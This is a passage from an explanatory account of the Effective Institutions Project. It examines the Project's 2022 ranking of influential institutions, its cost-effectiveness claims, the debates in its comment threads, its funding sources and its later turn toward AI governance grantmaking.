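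The Project wanted to study these institutions further and did not advise anyone to start reforming them at once. It suggested possible projects, such as setting up a unit within the National Security Council on existential risks from new technologies. It also used the ranking to support its system-centred approach.

### Where "20 to 200 times" comes from

For the long-term figure, the Effective Institutions Project looked at a database of published estimates and judged by eye that existential risk over the next century was about 8%. It thought well-funded reform across all 41 institutions could reduce this by up to 1.2 percentage points. The top ten institutions accounted for just over 70% of that reduction, or about 0.84 points, which is the "one-tenth of total existential risk" in the summary.

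The comparison with charities takes a few more steps:

1. The model assumes $100 million for each institution, so ten institutions cost $1 billion.
2. At $25 per WELLBY, anti-malaria work would turn $1 billion into 40 million WELLBYs.
3. The Project's lower estimate for the top ten is 900 million WELLBYs over ten years, about 22 times as many.
4. Its higher estimate is 7 billion, or 175 times as many, which the Project rounded to 200.

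Seven billion WELLBYs, spread over the world's eight billion people, would raise everyone's life satisfaction by almost a tenth of a point in each of the ten years, at a cost of about 12 cents a person. That result isn't logically impossible, but it would need much better evidence than 41 short profiles.

Zürich is the only completed reform for which the Project published a calculation, and its median estimate was 0.4 times that of anti-malaria work. The claimed multiples are therefore 50 to 500 times the Project's own estimate for a real campaign. Part of the gap arises because Zürich's figure includes the likelihood of failure, whereas the multiples describe the most that hypothetical, well-designed strategies might achieve. The Project warned that any actual campaign would achieve only some of this, but the summary gives the multiples as what the investment "would be worth".

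In the comments, a reader whom Moss addressed as David asked how much the existential-risk reduction was supposed to cost. He noted that if it took $100 billion over the century, the result would be in line with other published estimates. Moss answered that the right figure was about one percentage point of risk reduction per $1 billion, which is a hundred times more favourable. He added that the team had focused more on the relative importance of institutions than on absolute numbers, so people should take the absolute numbers with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt". David still found the estimate quite optimistic.

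Moss's defence supports the ranking, since an error that inflates every institution's estimate equally leaves their order unchanged. It does not support a claim to outperform GiveWell's charities, because that comparison depends on the absolute numbers.

### Guessing who can be influenced

The ranking was meant to combine an institution's importance with the chance of changing it. A commenter who worked in AI governance suspected that it depended almost entirely on importance. Meta, for example, reached both top tens even though the Effective Institutions Project itself reported that the company's leaders had mostly not changed course under pressure from regulators and employees. The commenter also pointed out that if one president can easily reorganise the White House, the next can easily undo the changes.

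Moss replied that the model did take such concerns into account. Unless the team had evidence about a particular institution, it assumed that large, bureaucratic bodies and those socially distant from effective altruism were harder to influence. The team included people who worked at a big technology company, at the World Bank and in the British government. But he accepted that judging an institution's capacity for change usually takes inside knowledge, which the team lacked for most of the list. He had considered dropping the model and publishing only the survey, but kept it because he had learned how robust the results were by changing its assumptions.

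The commenter's suspicion seems right, partly because the model multiplies its inputs. The stakes can differ a thousandfold between institutions, while guesses about how far reform could improve them will usually differ much less, so the final ranking will mostly follow the stakes. Eight of the thirteen institutions were also among those that experts named most often when asked only about power. The Project took this overlap as a reason to start with the most powerful institutions, but the model would probably have produced the overlap anyway.

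### Is the opportunity really concentrated?

Sam Hilton, who had earlier disputed the scope of the cause, questioned the finding that a few institutions offered most of the opportunity. The experts had nominated powerful institutions, and the model covered only institutions already thought powerful, so it could not show that smaller ones offered less. He noted that campaigners against caged hens had won over companies before they turned to policymakers. He could also imagine $100 million doing more good through university careers services than through the president's office.

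Moss answered that a trial at a smaller institution could count as part of a strategy aimed at a larger one and draw on the same $100 million. He conceded the point about careers services. Even if opportunity is concentrated in a few institutions when they are compared individually, a reform spread across hundreds of them may still do more good per dollar.

He would be at least somewhat surprised if the top ten's 70% share fell below 55% once the team had modelled all 77 shortlisted institutions. That guess is reasonable, since it would hold as long as the 36 missing institutions offered, on average, no more than about three-quarters as much as the profiled ones outside the top ten. But those 36 come from the same shortlist of prominent bodies, so adding them would not answer Hilton. If each of the 1,166 institutions on the long list without a profile offered a thousandth of what the 41 profiled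 ones offered together, the top ten's share would drop to about a third.

The article called the opportunities "highly concentrated", but Moss told Hilton that his confidence in this claim was "moderately low" and that he regarded it as a working hypothesis. He also pointed out that the article had introduced the claim with the word "suggest". As a quick test, Hilton proposed putting a few clearly less powerful bodies through the model, such as business schools or the unit that implements the Biological Weapons Convention. This would not have been conclusive, but it was a better test than adding more famous institutions.

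### Unlike institutions and a hidden spreadsheet

A commenter named Charlie doubted that comparing Amazon with Congress made sense. He thought the president had vastly more power than the Gates Foundation, and that Meta could reach people's minds in ways no government could. Moss replied that technology companies also differ enormously from one another, so restricting the list to one sector wouldn't solve the problem. He had always expected to recommend something different for each institution. This is a fair answer for choosing where to look, since a common unit lets a donor compare very different institutions. But because the recommendations would differ, the ranking gives almost no guidance on what to do next.

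Readers could not check any of this at first, because the Effective Institutions Project published its conclusions without the model. A commenter, MathiasKB, was unwilling to change his views based on calculations he couldn't see. Moss offered to send the spreadsheet to anyone who asked, saying he worried that people would share it without the context. He then changed his mind and posted it for everyone. David's questions about cost drew on that spreadsheet.

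### How far AI risk shapes the list

Most of the institutions in both top tens were likely to play a central part in developing or governing advanced AI. The Effective Institutions Project acknowledged that this was the dominant factor in its longtermist ranking. The database it used estimated a much higher existential risk from AI than from other sources. If the database included too many researchers unusually pessimistic about AI, the ranking was biased in the same way. The World Health Organization missed the longtermist top ten because the database estimated a much lower risk from pandemics.

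When the commenter from AI governance asked about this, Moss said he wouldn't read too much into it. He thought that, apart from OpenAI and DeepMind, the list mainly showed that institutions that are powerful for other reasons will also matter for AI. That is plausible for the White House or the European Union, which would rank high on almost any list of powerful bodies.

The Project was struck by how closely the ten-year and hundred-year rankings agreed, but recognised that its method partly explained this. The ten-year model included extreme scenarios, some of them existential, and gave institutions credit every year for preparing for them. When the team left out extreme scenarios, the African Union scored highly, because it serves a continent of 1.3 billion people and is still being built. The method didn't explain all of the agreement, since the US presidency, Google, Meta and the Politburo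 stayed near the top even on the lower-bound estimates.

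## What became of the working group, and what part did AI play in its work?

The working group became a nonprofit that advises donors. By about 2024 it was devoting most of its resources to AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. It began with a first official meetup at an effective altruism conference in London in 2019. Moss and colleagues explored the subject informally for about a year and launched the group in December 2020 with no paid staff.

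Moss had told Sam Hilton that the group would keep its name for the time being, but by June 2021 it was calling itself the Effective Institutions Project. The new name kept "institutions" and dropped "decision-making", which is closer to the emphasis Hilton wanted, though the group still described its aim as better decisions.

### Five plans for 2021

The founders planned five projects for their first year. They hoped to be ready by the end of 2021 to recommend where effort would do the most good.

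| Plan | What came of it |
| --- | --- |
| Rank the world's most important institutions | A framework in August 2021 and a ranking in March 2022 |
| Review which interventions work | A research group took this on but seems never to have published a review |
| Write a research agenda | A survey on the scope of the field in June 2021, but apparently no agenda |
| Build a directory of publications, organisations and tools | Still in progress in April 2022 |
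| Connect people who already do related work | Online discussion groups and a five-week course |

The latest post on the EA Forum's *Effective Institutions Project* page is from April 2023. The posts there include no review of interventions and no second ranking, although Moss had talked of extending the first ranking to all 77 shortlisted institutions.

The missing review matters most. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, gave the Australian Catholic University and the research group READI $29,226 for it (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021, *May-August 2021*). Michael Noetel was to lead the project, and a research assistant would do most of the work. They would gather existing systematic reviews of ways to improve institutional decisions and compare the results. This might have shown which methods were worth their cost.

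The founders put this review after the ranking because they wanted to know which institutions mattered most before working out how to engage with them. Moss worked in a similar order with his consulting clients, an approach that guards against settling on a favourite tool too early.

But the ranking needed estimates of how far reform could improve each institution, and a review of past reforms would have been the natural source. The Project had to guess instead, and would have done better to carry out at least a quick review first. It began advising donors before anyone had answered its own question about whether any intervention works reliably at scale.

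### A cautious funder

The group had asked the EA Infrastructure Fund for $70,000, mostly to pay for Moss's time. It received $20,417, enough for him to work on the framework part-time for three or four months. The manager who assessed the request explained the reasons at length in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report.

The manager credited the group with reviving interest in a cause that had been mostly inactive since 2017, and noted that more than 220 people had joined its Slack workspace. The manager also saw this success as a reason for caution, because a group that shapes a young field can attract a lot of talent and money, and may do harm or discourage better projects if it uses them badly. The manager therefore wanted strong evidence that the group's leaders could choose the right priorities, but volunteers had run the group and had published little that could show this.

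The fund's managers asked other people about the group. Most who had worked closely with it were positive, while the sceptics tended to know less about it. One manager also suspected a cultural gap between the fund and people interested in institutions, who drew on different ideas and had different professional networks. Because this gap made it easy to misjudge the group, the manager preferred a small grant that would let its leaders prove themselves.

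The manager had a deeper doubt about the cause itself. It was unclear to the manager, for example, whether the world would be safer if the US Department of Defense became better at forecasting progress in AI. The manager thought that "literally no one in the world" had a well-considered answer to many such questions. Answering them would take close knowledge of the institution and its field, and a general tool such as forecasting might only help an institution pursue its existing goals.

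The manager pointed to AI governance, where people had made more progress by working on it full-time and learning a great deal about the technology and particular governments. The manager wanted others to do the same for foreign aid, animal welfare, nuclear security and other fields, and doubted the value of a broad strategy for improving institutions in general.

The ranking did little to answer this objection. Non-specialists wrote most of its profiles, and the Project put off deciding what to change at each institution. A specialist might well have found that the best-known reform for one of the top ten would make things worse.

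Later in 2021 the fund gave another $25,000 for five months of work on the ranking, with some of the money going towards the READI review and the group's discussion spaces. Daniel and colleagues reported that the fund's managers still thought the area needed stronger foundations before it could use large sums well. The two grants total $45,417, which fits the EA Forum figure of over $45,000 by July 2022. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, lists $95,000 for 2021. A later grant that year might explain the difference, but the fund's own reports are the better source for these two grants.

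### From volunteers to advisers

Much larger sums came from outside the movement. The Packard Foundation, an American grantmaker, gave $300,000 in core support to what it called a newly established working group. According to InfluenceWatch, this was an 18-month grant made in 2022.

That December, Moss announced a pilot grant fund in *Introducing the Effective Institutions Project Innovation Fund*. By then the Project described itself as a philanthropic advisory and research organisation. It had found nearly 200 possible projects to support and done preliminary evaluations of 45. It planned to fund some itself and refer others to donors, and expected to decide by the end of January 2023.

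The fund's one firm requirement was that a project should lead at least one important institution to act differently. Among those that met it, the Project looked for ones that would matter a great deal if they succeeded and that had a clear plan for changing an institution's behaviour. Moss gave the example of an industry whose members would all gain from cooperating but fail to do so. Paying researchers to write articles about the problem would be a vague plan, while bringing the main companies together, with a method of negotiation that had worked in other high-stakes talks, would be a clearer one.

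The most promising candidates then went through the Project's specific-strategy model, which it had tried on Zürich's aid budget. Moss intended the results mainly as a check on whether the reasoning was coherent. This was a more modest use of numbers than the comparison with GiveWell's top charities in the ranking nine months earlier.

The Project had strong ties to both effective altruist and mainstream donors, and Moss thought it could add most by introducing each group to projects the other already knew. He expected about equal numbers of recommendations from inside the movement, from its edges and from outside it. This role suited an organisation with few staff and many contacts, but it made the Project's effect harder to measure, because a donor might have found the same project anyway.

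The Project does not seem to have published a list of the fund's grants. It may still have made some, since Moss had warned that some recommendations would be more confidential than others, partly to respect grantees' wishes. The fund also has a public donation page, *EIP Innovation Fund*. But without a list of grants, outsiders can't judge how well the Project chose them.

### How AI became the main work

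In 2022 Moss cautioned against reading too much into how many of the ranked institutions were central to AI. His support for work on dangerous AI didn't depend on longtermism.

The Project later described AI as a larger part of its history. In a statement from about 2024, it called AI governance "a core focus for the organization since its founding in 2021" and said the subject now took most of its resources. The statement appears in *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, published by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving and supported and endorsed the Project.

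The Project's early publications don't support the claim about 2021. The launch post mentioned AI safety only as an established cause that got more attention than institutions. None of the five plans was about AI, and the framework's worked examples were Zürich's aid budget and the Food and Drug Administration. AI dominated the longtermist half of the 2022 ranking, but mainly because of the risk estimates the Project had borrowed. The first publication clearly about AI seems to be *A Funder's Guide to AI Governance*, which InfluenceWatch dates to September 2023. The staff may have worked on AI privately before then, but it more likely became the Project's main public work in 2023.

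Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, made a grant of $400,000 over two years for fundraising, advice to donors, research and outreach on AI, according to *Effective Institutions Project AI governance work*.

Money for other work came in at the same time. The Hewlett Foundation, another large American funder, gave $350,000 in April 2024 for a project to revitalise American governance, according to its *Effective Institutions Project* entry. The Packard Foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* entry lists $150,000 for the same project that year and $150,000 for general support in 2025.

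The Project received at least $500,000 in 2024 for work on American government. Impala's *Effective Institutions Project*, a summary of the organisation's finances, lists total revenue of $1.7 million for that year. AI work could therefore have taken most of the resources, but there seems to be no public breakdown to confirm this.

Founders Pledge described several kinds of AI work. The Project brought together people from rival camps in AI policy to find reforms they could all support. It connected the major AI companies with safety researchers and published research, some of it by insiders, arguing for institutional changes. It also commissioned reports on how particular bodies, such as the US National Security Council, could respond better to AI. The Council had appeared in both of the ranking's top-ten lists, so in this case, at least, the Project followed up on one of its own priorities.

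Much of the remaining work was for donors. The Project ran a workshop with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute to help funders of AI work clarify their strategies. It also planned six teaching sessions for donors with a partner, Forward Global, and commissioned research on how the 2024 elections might affect American AI policy. It had earlier worked with Metaculus on a wider set of forecasts, the *Effective Institutions Project* (2023), a collection of 11 questions about the future of important institutions, open until 2030.

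There is little evidence that any of this changed a decision. The Project's most impressive figure is that people at the workshop planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy in 2024. This shows that the Project could attract important donors, but they were going to spend that money anyway, and we can't tell from the figure whether any of them spent it differently afterwards. Asking each donor about their plans before and after the workshop would have been a better test.

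Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommends four organisations to donors, including the Project, which was apparently chosen for coordinating the major players in AI. The recommendation shows that an outside adviser had examined the Project and thought well of it. But Founders Pledge wrote mostly about the Project's potential to influence AI companies and governments, and gave no example of one that had changed its behaviour.

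### How the 2022 ranking has aged

In *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement*, the 2022 article that presented the ranking, the Project judged OpenAI relatively open to correction because it was small and had altruistic roots. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had the formal power to correct the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode suggests that a small company can be very hard to correct if its staff are united against the change.

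The Project mentioned Anthropic only as a company founded by people who had left OpenAI. Anthropic has since become one of the leading AI developers, so a list meant to guide work over ten years left out an important institution that already existed. The Project's high ranking of Amazon, based partly on its cloud computing, held up better. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and become its main cloud provider. Because new companies can rise very quickly in AI, the Project would have needed to update its ranking regularly to keep it useful to donors.

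### The organisation now

The group is still called the Effective Institutions Project and is a tax-exempt American nonprofit. Grantable's *Effective Institutions Project Inc*, which reproduces details from the group's 2024 tax filing, lists Moss as its full-time chief executive. The group's general description of itself on a donation website, *Effective Institutions Project*, still covers institutions of every kind.

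The same page advertises the Foundation Layer Fund, which makes grants to prepare for AI that is as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Tyler John, the Project's Senior AI Program Officer, manages it. The fund supports research to make AI follow instructions reliably, and technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to check that countries keep to treaties. It also funds defences against pandemics that AI could help cause, ways to prevent a few people from gaining too much power, and training and infrastructure in all these areas.

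The new fund differs greatly from the founders' original plan, which was to find the most important institutions and then choose a remedy for each. The fund starts from one issue and pays for technical research as well as institutional reform, an approach that is "issue-centred" in the Project's own terms. The change brings the Project closer to the specialisation that the EA Infrastructure Fund's manager recommended in 2021, although the manager had hoped it would spread to fields other than AI.

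### Who took up the idea

The clearest sign of influence on others comes from Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics that could do a lot of good. Its 2023 profile, *Improving Institutional Decision-Making*, uses the Project's distinction between how altruistic an institution's decisions are and how competently it makes them. It suggests research on both, including how to give institutions an incentive to adopt more altruistic goals.

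The profile's writers thanked Michael Noetel, who would later lead the READI review, and Jam Kraprayoon, who had advertised jobs for the Project on the Forum a few months earlier. So the idea had reached another organisation, but partly through people who already worked with the Project. There is less evidence that it spread to the governments and companies whose decisions Moss wanted to improve.
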